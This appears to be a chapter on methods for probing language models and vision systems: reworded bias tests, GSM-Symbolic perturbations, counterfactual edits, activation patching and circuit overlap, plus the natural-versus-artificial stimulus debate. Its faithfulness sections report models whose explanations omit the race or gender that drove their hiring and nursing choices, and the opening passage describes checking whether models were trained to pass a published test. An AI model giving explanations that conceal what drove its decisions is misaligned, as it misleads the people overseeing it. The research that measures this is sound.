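Changing "is" to "was" more than triples both percentages. But the two percentages in each row are close, so the wording mainly affects how strongly RoBERTa links any trait with men. Comparing positive and negative traits within a template tests whether RoBERTa associates men with better traits than women. The difference between the two percentages ranges only from about −4 to 3 points.

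Rewording can also reveal whether a developer has trained a model to pass a published test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) applied this check to two commercial models that rated places on topics such as how intelligent the residents are. Neither model was less biased under the original wording than under four alternatives. However, when the prompts gave places as coordinates, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61%, so a bias score based on the remaining answers may cover a different set of places. Luna's ratings on social topics also clustered tightly around 5.0, so its near-zero bias score shows only that its ratings rarely express biased associations, not that it has none.

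### Adding realistic details to a hiring decision

A model can pass a simple name-swap test and fail a more realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked models whether to interview candidates, using real IT résumés with the names changed. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four open models.

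The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points. Wherever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

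Meta's description contains phrases about diversity that might explain the result, but the bias was about as large after the researchers removed them. The bias in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the top-10% test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Because the two instructions interacted, an experimenter who tested one change at a time could have concluded that reasoning removes the bias.

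As in the mug example, some of these changes may come from the scale of measurement. Suppose a name raises the log odds of an interview by 0.4. This adds about 10 percentage points if the interview rate is 50%, but less than 2 if it is 95%. A new instruction that moves the overall rate towards 50% would therefore make the same bias look larger. Reporting log odds, as Tamkin and colleagues did, would help show how much of the bias the added details create.

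Résumés can signal race even without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a predominantly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. The researchers acknowledge that a university also signals prestige and academic focus. Their best evidence that race was responsible is that altering the models' internal representation of race reduced the difference between the two groups.

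### Arithmetic with new names and numbers

Arithmetic templates have an advantage over templates about hiring decisions because every filled-in problem has a correct answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. They filled each template 50 times with different names and numbers, then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

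Accuracy varied from set to set, even though the same steps solve every version of a problem. It varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers did. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18. The models were inconsistent on some templates, but no more than we would expect from their average accuracy.

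Most models also did better on the original problems than on the new versions, possibly because they had seen the originals in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and proposed that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight of the 20 had a significant change in accuracy. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. After the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One of the eight, phi-2, had no significant drop when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its original drop came from arithmetic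 mistakes rather than from choosing the wrong steps.

The non-significant results for the other 12 models don't rule out a drop, since there were only 100 original problems to compare with. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) corrected ambiguous templates and tested more recent open models in 15 languages. Accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the new versions across all languages. In English the drop was 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 4.0. The effect seems real but small. With 100 templates, the standard error for one model in one language was about 2.3 points, and halving that error would take 400 templates.

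### The five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy when they added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0% and Phi-3-mini's by more than 65 percentage points.

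Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. However, someone solving a problem about kiwis might wonder why it mentions that some are small if their size doesn't affect the answer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were not public, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them as irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes his score. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 problems with irrelevant clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

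GPT-4o's result is the most informative of the three because the test used its August 2024 version, so progress in AI cannot explain why it did better on the checked problems. Ambiguous clauses therefore probably caused much of the original drop too. However, a language model chose which problems to keep, and this can remove valid items that models get wrong, as Tang and Qu found with minimal pairs. A second check by Opus kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, but Opus is also a language model. Giving the same problems to people would show whether they also subtract the small kiwis.

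Results for other models depend on the test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a parametric test that adds irrelevant context to the same 100 problems in graded steps. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, while the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini held up. But in *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 20% of its accuracy when the problems contained two irrelevant statements. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of 14 to 20 points for reasoning models on Bangla problems. These tests used different problems and added statements as well as different languages, so a fair comparison would translate the same problems and statements.

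### Rewriting one concept

Some concepts can't be changed by filling a single slot in a template. A restaurant review may convey slow service across several sentences, and making the service fast means rewriting all of them. Crowdworkers did this kind of rewriting for *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for estimating how real-world concepts affect language models. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues instead had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, then rewrite the question so that one concept changed or disappeared and the rest stayed the same.

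One example uses two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A is 54, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B is 26, enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. GPT-3.5 chose between them 100 times, and then again after the researchers swapped their genders.

| | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| A is a man, B is a woman | 26% | 74% |
| A is a woman, B is a man | 70% | 30% |

Averaged over the two versions, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 72% of the time and candidate B 52% of the time. Gender therefore strongly affected its choices, while the combined differences in age and character had almost no effect. Yet its explanations mentioned traits or skills in about 84% of cases and age in about 67%, but never gender.

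To compare effects with explanations more generally, Matton and colleagues measure how far an edit changes the probabilities of the answers:

effect = Σ P′(y) log(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the edit. The effect is zero if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged. In the nursing example it is 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms. If a concept has several alternative values, the researchers average over them. They then calculate how often the model's explanations imply that each concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the effect across concepts. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

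On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the uncertainty intervals overlap too much for this ranking to be reliable. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that their actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it frequently chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that the mention of wealth had triggered safety training, which the explanations left out.

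Karvonen and Marks found a similar omission in their hiring experiment. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. Some borderline decisions might have changed after any small edit, so swapping names within a group would be a useful control here too. But random changes would not consistently favour the same groups, whereas Claude's interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates.

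### When a rewrite changes too much

These comparisons rely on edits that change only the intended concept. In one medical question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, though this did not appear in the model's explanations. The sentence that describes her as alert also describes her as anorexic, so if the edit removed both facts, the effect could come from the diagnosis instead. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's edits sometimes contained errors.

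An edit can also be too narrow. If two facts support the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses both. The measured effect of each would then be near zero, and an accurate explanation that mentioned them would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once in such cases.

A model can also edit a text to reverse its own answer, which tests whether it can predict which changes would alter that answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the share of successful edits rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. Larger models may be better at identifying what drives their answers, or just at writing effective edits. The edited texts stayed close in meaning to the originals, so wholesale rewriting is an unlikely explanation, but a small edit can still change two concepts.

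A researcher can estimate how much rewriting alone changes the answers by having the same editor paraphrase each text without changing any of the listed concepts. If the paraphrases change the answers as much as the edits do, the experiment has not isolated the concept's effect.

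## Paired prompts that locate a concept inside a language model

Changing one detail of a prompt shows whether it affects a model's output, but not which parts of the model are responsible. A researcher who can read and alter the activations can look for those parts by running both versions and copying activations from one run into the other. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, illustrate this with two prompts that stop just before the verb:

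- The book on the table
- The books on the table

The model should continue the "book" prompt with a singular verb such as "is" and the "books" prompt with a plural one such as "are". Minimal pairs test whether it does, but the aim here is to find the components that carry the subject's number to the verb.

### Activation patching

Most current language models are transformers. For each token of the prompt, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads copy in information from earlier tokens, while MLP blocks (groups of units) process each token's numbers separately. The model predicts the verb from the list for the last token, "table", so attention has to copy information about whether the subject is singular or plural to that list from an earlier token.

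Activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the "book" prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the "books" prompt and record the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.
3. Run the "books" prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the "book" run. Let the rest of the computation continue and record the probabilities again.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component. If patching one attention head makes "is" much more probable, that head carries information about grammatical number. The prompts need the same number of tokens, or the activations after the changed noun will not line up.

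*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the direction of patching matters. Copying a "book" activation into the "books" run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the singular verb. Copying a "books" activation into the "book" run tests whether the component is necessary to produce that verb. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry the subject's number, disabling one may change little because the other still works, so neither appears necessary.

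Researchers can also patch a single connection between two components, known as an edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Wu and Barez, 2026, *Query Circuits*), so finding a circuit by hand is slow. One automatic method, ACDC, replaces the activation on each edge with its value from the contrast prompt and removes the edge from the circuit if the output hardly changes. Faster methods estimate the effects of all the edges at once, but somewhat less accurately.

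### Measuring faithfulness

To check a circuit, the researcher runs the "book" prompt through its edges while holding every other edge at its value from the "books" run. Wu and colleagues measure the model's preference as

M = P(singular verbs) − P(plural verbs)

Faithfulness is the circuit's change in M divided by the whole model's change:

faithfulness = [M(circuit, book) − M(model, books)] / [M(model, book) − M(model, books)]

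These probabilities are invented:

| Run | Singular verbs | Plural verbs | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, "book" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Whole model, "books" | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Circuit, "book" | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The whole model's preference changes by 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60 and the circuit's by 0.18 − (−0.30) = 0.48, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. A circuit with no edges would score 0 and one with every edge would score 1, so researchers look for small circuits with scores near 1. A high score does not rule out other circuits that could reproduce the behaviour.

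### The indirect-object task

The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which studied GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a book to", the model should continue with "Alice", the indirect object. The contrast prompt replaces the second "Bob" with a third name, such as "Carol". Either Alice or Bob could then receive the book, so the prompt no longer favours "Alice".

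Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a short procedure that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. When they disabled the main heads, they found that backup heads partly took over.

If the correct name always came first, a model could succeed by repeating the first name in the prompt, so Wu and colleagues use templates with both name orders.

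Many researchers have since referred to "the" circuit for this task, as though a model had only one circuit for each task. That assumption is doubtful if a different sample of prompts produces a different circuit.

### Different templates, different edges

Wu and colleagues tested the assumption on agreement, using 15 templates and 1,000 prompts. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt and measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped:

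overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Two circuits of 800 edges that share 400, for example, have an overlap of 400/1,200, or about 0.33. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, including the indirect-object task. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task, since nobody can test every possible wording.

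However, the templates differ in the subject's position as well as in wording. In "The book from the tables", the model has to get the subject's number from an earlier word. In six of the 15 templates, the noun that changes is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to "parent". The number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. If this is what separates the two groups, the circuits may differ because the templates require different computations.

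Three other templates change two words. In one pair, "The senator likes to watch television shows and" becomes "The senators like to watch television shows and". The model could take the next verb's number from "likes" or "like" instead of from the noun, so a circuit that scores well here need not track the subject.

Low overlap would matter less if a circuit from one template worked on another. In one test, Wu and colleagues ran the circuit from the senators prompt on "The teachers the parent", with "The teachers the parents" as the contrast. The whole model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 and the circuit from the teachers prompt favoured it by 0.07, but the senators circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

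A simpler explanation for the negative score is that the circuit carries no useful information. Such a circuit would also score below zero, because every edge outside it keeps its value from the contrast prompt, which should favour the wrong form. The score would show a reversed effect only if it were lower than the model's score on the contrast prompt, which the researchers do not report. In the other direction, the circuit from the parent prompt transferred fairly well, scoring 0.26 on the senators prompt compared with 0.35 for the whole model.

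### Different edges, similar results

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed and varied the frequency of its words. In their main task, copying, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The contrast prompt replaced the repeated words with other random ones.

They drew words of matched length from four frequency bands and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times in each of the five conditions with new words each time, and extracted 75 circuits. The table shows the average overlap between circuits and their accuracy on the copying task.

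| Model size (parameters) | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same task and word-frequency band had an overlap of only 0.385. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less. Yet the circuits worked almost as well in other conditions as in their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the model has several routes that can perform the same task, and that small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

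They also swapped activations at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This is stronger evidence that the bands share a mechanism, because it does not depend on which edges ACDC selected.

One exception to this interchangeability is not visible in the average accuracies. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands scored only 71.7% on lower-frequency words. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, because the low-frequency circuits had more edges. The difference mostly reversed when they repeated the experiment with agreement, so it does not seem to be a general effect of frequency.

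Finding no difference in mechanism is informative only if the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers impaired only the memorised answers. In these six models, components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and overlap between the rules was 0.211. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

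In the agreement experiment, the circuits lost at most 1.9 percentage points when tested on words of matched length from other frequency bands. All the prompts followed one sentence pattern, so the mechanism may still change with wording even if it does not change with word frequency. The result is therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding.

Low overlap does not prove that two circuits use different mechanisms, because circuits that do the same job can also have low overlap. The overlap between Wu and colleagues' two groups was much lower than any in the table, which is a reason to suspect different mechanisms. Testing circuits from each group on templates from the other would be more direct.

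### An agreement circuit across templates

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for an agreement circuit in the model Pythia-1b using paired prompts such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They chose nouns that were single tokens in both singular and plural so that token positions matched within each pair.

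The final circuit has 18 units and one attention head. Ten of the units act at the subject and are strongly active for plural nouns but close to zero for singular nouns and for words that aren't nouns, so in these units the singular is the absence of a plural signal. The head carries the signal to the last word, where three units push the output towards the correct verb form and five push it away. One direction in the head's output accounts for nearly all of the head's effect.

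Yao and colleagues measure the model's preference as a gap, G, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. G was 3.48 for the original prompts, which means that the correct form was typically about 32 times as probable as the other, and −3.48 for the contrast prompts. When the researchers patched the circuit's activations from the contrast prompts into the originals, G fell to −2.29. Their sufficiency score compares this change with the full difference:

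sufficiency = [3.48 − (−2.29)] / [3.48 − (−3.48)] = 5.77/6.96 = 83%

They then tested the same 18 units and head on other kinds of prompt, again patching between singular and plural versions.

| Prompt | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
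| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 82% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The circuit therefore transfers well to most of these wordings, which is evidence that this model does not use a separate mechanism for each template. It also worked with new nouns and verbs. But the test does not cover prompts such as "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to the second noun. GPT-2 small may also work differently from Pythia-1b. Running Wu and colleagues' templates through this test would address both gaps.

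The adverb produced the clearest failure. The model still strongly preferred the correct verb after "often", with a G of 3.70, and patching the circuit lowered G only to 0.56. Components outside the circuit must therefore carry much of the number information in these prompts. Yao and colleagues suggest that the units at the last word may work only after a noun phrase. That explanation is hard to reconcile with "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb and still has a sufficiency of 80%.

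A circuit can also change while the behaviour stays much the same, so testing the behaviour alone can miss the change. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b already chose the right verb in both versions of 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. At step 2,000, two heads in a later layer carried most of the number information, and the head in the final circuit had almost no effect.

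### Choosing the contrast prompt

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. "Book" and "books" both lead to a verb, so comparing them cannot show how the model predicts that a verb comes next. In the indirect-object task, both prompts call for a person's name, so finding the components that detect this would require a different contrast, such as a prompt that calls for a place. Prompts can also differ too much. Replacing "The book" with "Some children" would change the noun's meaning as well as its number, so patching could find components that respond to either.

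The contrast also has to change the output substantially. Wu and Barez looked for the circuits behind a model's answers to individual multiple-choice questions. They made each contrast question by removing the information that pointed to the answer, and scored the model by the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The table shows two of their examples.

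| | Model, original question | Model, contrast question | Circuit, original question | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |

For question 1, the contrast changed the model's score by only 0.12, so a modest difference between circuit and model produced a faithfulness of 2.15. For question 2, removing the supposedly useful information made the model more likely to choose the correct answer. The circuit did worse than the model did on either version, yet its faithfulness was above 1.

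Wu and Barez propose a score that cannot leave the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − |model − circuit| / |model − contrast|

The new measure sets the score to 0 if the result is negative. The circuit for question 1 scores 0 and the one for question 2 scores 0.68. This prevents impossible values but does not correct for a poor contrast. For question 2, the measure still compares the circuit's error with the effect of removing information that did not help the model.

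Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the choice of contrast prompts matters. They used the same circuit and the same patched prompts but took the opposite-number activations from different templates. For prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", sufficiency was 84% when the activations came from other prompts of the same kind, 95–97% when they came from the two kinds of clause, and 59% when they came from prompts such as "The guards". A researcher who used only the shortest prompts as contrasts would have concluded that the circuit explained much less of the model's behaviour.

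A researcher can set activations to zero or to their average over many prompts instead of using a contrast prompt, which can also change the conclusion. With contrast prompts, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges specific to one frequency band improved accuracy on that band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than on others. This advantage almost disappeared when they used zeros, but zeros also reduced the accuracy of the larger models' circuits to near chance, which left little room for any advantage to appear.

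### Counting characters in a line

Grammatical number in English nouns has two levels, singular and plural. Other concepts vary in degree, and patching between two prompts tests only two points on the scale. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a graded concept in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Much of a language model's training text has lines of limited width, so the model has to predict when a line will end. It receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the line.

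In one pair of prompts, the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" or "element with atomic number 50, also called", and earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters per line. Both versions are 42 characters long, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters and "tin" only to 46. The model should therefore start a new line before "aluminum" but continue the current one with "tin". Because both lines are the same length, the pair isolates the effect of the next word's length.

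To vary the count itself, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped the text at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Because the widths vary, a count of 40 characters since the last break can fall near the beginning of a line or near its end. At a single width, the count would determine how many characters were left before the next break. High counts are still confounded with width, since only lines at least 140 characters wide can reach a count of 140.

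The researchers then plotted the average activation of each feature found by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder against the character count. Ten features had smooth tuning curves. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. The curves overlap, so usually two features are active together, and their relative strength indicates the count more precisely than either could alone. The curves are also wider at higher counts, much as animals distinguish large numbers less precisely than small ones.

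When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of its variation, so accurate linear prediction doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a curve is a good compromise because it makes different counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would, without needing a separate dimension for each one.

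The tuning curves and the probe show that the model encodes the count. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers removed the directions that encode the count from one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions to check that the damage did not come just from removing information.

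They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. For each new count c, they calculated

new activation = old activation − average for count 42 + average for count c

and made a corresponding change at the word before, "also". If the model uses the count, a low c should make "aluminum" fit on the line. Altering only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. This is a parametric version of patching, because the researchers can plot the probability of a line break against c instead of comparing two prompts.

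However, the averages may contain more than the character count. Lines with more characters usually have more words, and very high counts occur only in wide lines, so the substitution may also change the model's estimates of word count and line width. A stricter version would compute the averages from lines that differ in character count but have the same number of words and the same width.

A later study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), suggests that a clear representation of the count is not enough for accurate line breaks. It trained language models in several ways and measured how far their line breaks were from the correct place. The average error was 7.9 characters after training to represent the count as a plain number, 7.3 after training to arrange it along an idealised helix, and 4.6 after training on line breaking itself.

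## From controlled stimuli to natural inputs

Experiments with controlled stimuli show how a network treats inputs built for the experiment. In ordinary use, networks process natural inputs, such as photographs, customer complaints and unfinished computer programs, in which many properties vary together. Vision scientists have long argued about whether to use natural inputs to discover how a system works, or only to check what they have discovered by other means.

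### The dispute over natural images

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on the use of artificial and natural stimuli. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argued that physiologists should find mechanisms with artificial stimuli and use natural images to test the resulting models. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, considered natural stimuli vital for understanding how the brain processes what it normally sees. The two sides had the same goal. Rust and Dan had both co-written a review with Carandini, Demb and colleagues, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), which defines success as predicting how neurons respond to any stimulus, including natural ones.

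Rust and Movshon object to photographs mainly because their properties are correlated in complex ways. Suppose a cell's response is proportional to the brightness of one point, A, in an image. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similarly bright, so a nearby point B might have a correlation of 0.8 with A. The response will also have a correlation of 0.8 with B, although B has no effect on the cell. In random noise, where every point varies independently, the correlation with B would be about zero. Regression can separate the effects of A and B in photographs too, but only if the researcher assumes the right form for the cell's computation, such as a weighted sum of brightness, and that form is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

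Rust and Movshon also argued from past discoveries. Researchers had made five main additions to the early models of cells in V1, the area of cortex that Hubel and Wiesel studied, and had found all five with bars, striped gratings and similar patterns. One addition is contrast gain control, which allows a stimulus that has no effect alone to reduce a cell's response to another stimulus. This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because most experimenters used such patterns, so most discoveries would have come from them anyway. Rust and Movshon added that nobody had found a V1 response to natural images that the expanded model could not explain. But they acknowledged that nobody could yet fit the whole expanded model to a single cell, so nobody could have tested whether it explained those responses.

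In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, lecture slides based on a 2004 chapter written with Field, Olshausen listed "biased stimuli" among five problems with the accepted view of V1. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey allows 64⁶⁴ different images, more than 10¹⁰⁰, so experimenters can show only a tiny selection. Olshausen asked whether categories such as "simple" and "complex" cells were real or a result of testing cells with bars. Neurons are also nonlinear, so their responses to the parts of a scene may not predict their response to the whole. In one experiment that Olshausen cites, surrounding a small element with a texture of other elements reduced the responses of V1 cells by 34% on average. That texture was artificial, though, so artificial stimuli can also reveal the effects of context if experimenters vary it.

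Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) provided more direct evidence for natural stimuli by measuring how sensitive cells were to particular visual features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive in natural images, but simple cells were not. Using only random patterns would therefore have underestimated how well complex cells detect features in real scenes. The researchers traced the difference to how the components of a natural image line up, as at an edge, rather than to the amount of contrast at each scale. Ordinary photographs have both properties, so separating their effects requires a controlled comparison.

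The dispute continued at the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, where Movshon again defended synthetic stimuli and Johannes Burge argued that many models account very well for performance with artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. David Brainard proposed computer graphics as an intermediate choice, because an experimenter can control a rendered scene exactly and add the complexities of natural scenes step by step. Researchers still have to check that results from rendered scenes hold for real ones, as with the renders matched to photographs of real objects.

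### Natural speech and text

Language researchers make a similar case. *Introducing MEG-MASC* (2023), which presents brain recordings for studying natural speech, argues that factorial experiments often use isolated words or meaningless constructions, and these may not reveal how people normally process language. It adds that matching sentences for length, syntactic structure, plausibility and pronunciation is "often close to impossible".

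Natural material avoids some of this work, and other researchers can reuse the recordings to test hypotheses that nobody had in mind when making them. But *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (2024) notes that natural material can have low statistical power. One collection it describes uses a book chapter of just over 5,000 words. At 15 words per sentence, that is about 330 sentences, so a construction that occurs once in 1,000 sentences would probably not appear. BLiMP, in contrast, has 1,000 pairs for every construction it tests.

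Natural speech also has confounds. A recent study found that activity in the auditory cortex continued rhythmically after abrupt changes in the sound of speech, and attributed this to the brain's own rhythms. López-Madrona, Pesnot Lerousseau and Morillon (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Stimulus*, found a similar rhythm in the speech recordings, so the brain may have been responding to each sound in turn. The original result is therefore no longer good evidence for an internal rhythm, though the new finding does not rule one out.

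### A vision model fitted to photographs

Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, examined a model of human vision that researchers had fitted to a large database of photographs. Each photograph had been through some kind of distortion, such as heavy compression, and people had rated how visible the distortion was. In the model's last layer, each sensor prefers stripes of a particular width and angle, and neighbouring sensors reduce its response:

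response = e / (b + Σⱼ hⱼ eⱼ)

Here e is the strength of the sensor's own input, the eⱼ are the strengths of its neighbours' inputs, the hⱼ are their weights and b is a constant. If e is 10 and b is 5, the response falls from 1 to 0.25 when the neighbours' total contribution rises from 5 to 35. This reduction imitates masking, in which a busy background makes a pattern harder to see.

The model predicted people's ratings better than SSIM, a standard measure of image quality. The researchers then tested it on fine and coarse stripes against striped backgrounds. People find fine stripes harder to see on a background of fine stripes than on one of coarse stripes, but the model's response to fine stripes fell by the same amount on both backgrounds.

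Martinez-Garcia and colleagues blame the database, which contains no systematic examples of masking between coarse and fine patterns. The model's structure may also be responsible, because it allowed only sensors for the same width and angle to interact. The researchers built a second version with wider interactions but adjusted it by hand instead of fitting it to the ratings. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a more flexible model would have learned masking correctly from the photographs. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) suggests that it might have. In that study, a flexible model fitted to the responses of V1 neurons to natural stimuli learned that suppression depends on orientation.

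The comparison between the two versions is more worrying for anyone who relies on a natural benchmark. The adjusted version reproduced the main trends in masking, but its correlation with people's ratings did not differ significantly from the unadjusted version's. Testing on hundreds of distorted photographs therefore did not distinguish a model with realistic masking from one without it. A model can pass a test on natural images, which Rust and Movshon wanted as the final test, if few of the images test the mechanism it lacks.

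### One unit, several apparent concepts

Natural inputs can also suggest a concept that a network does not have. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for concepts in the final layer of BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They took one of these numbers, which they call neurons, at a time and found the ten sentences that gave it the highest values in each of four collections of text.

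The sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly differed between text collections. In text from the question-and-answer website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, and in novels, they were about characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently described unit 221 as a detector of song questions, dates or pockets.

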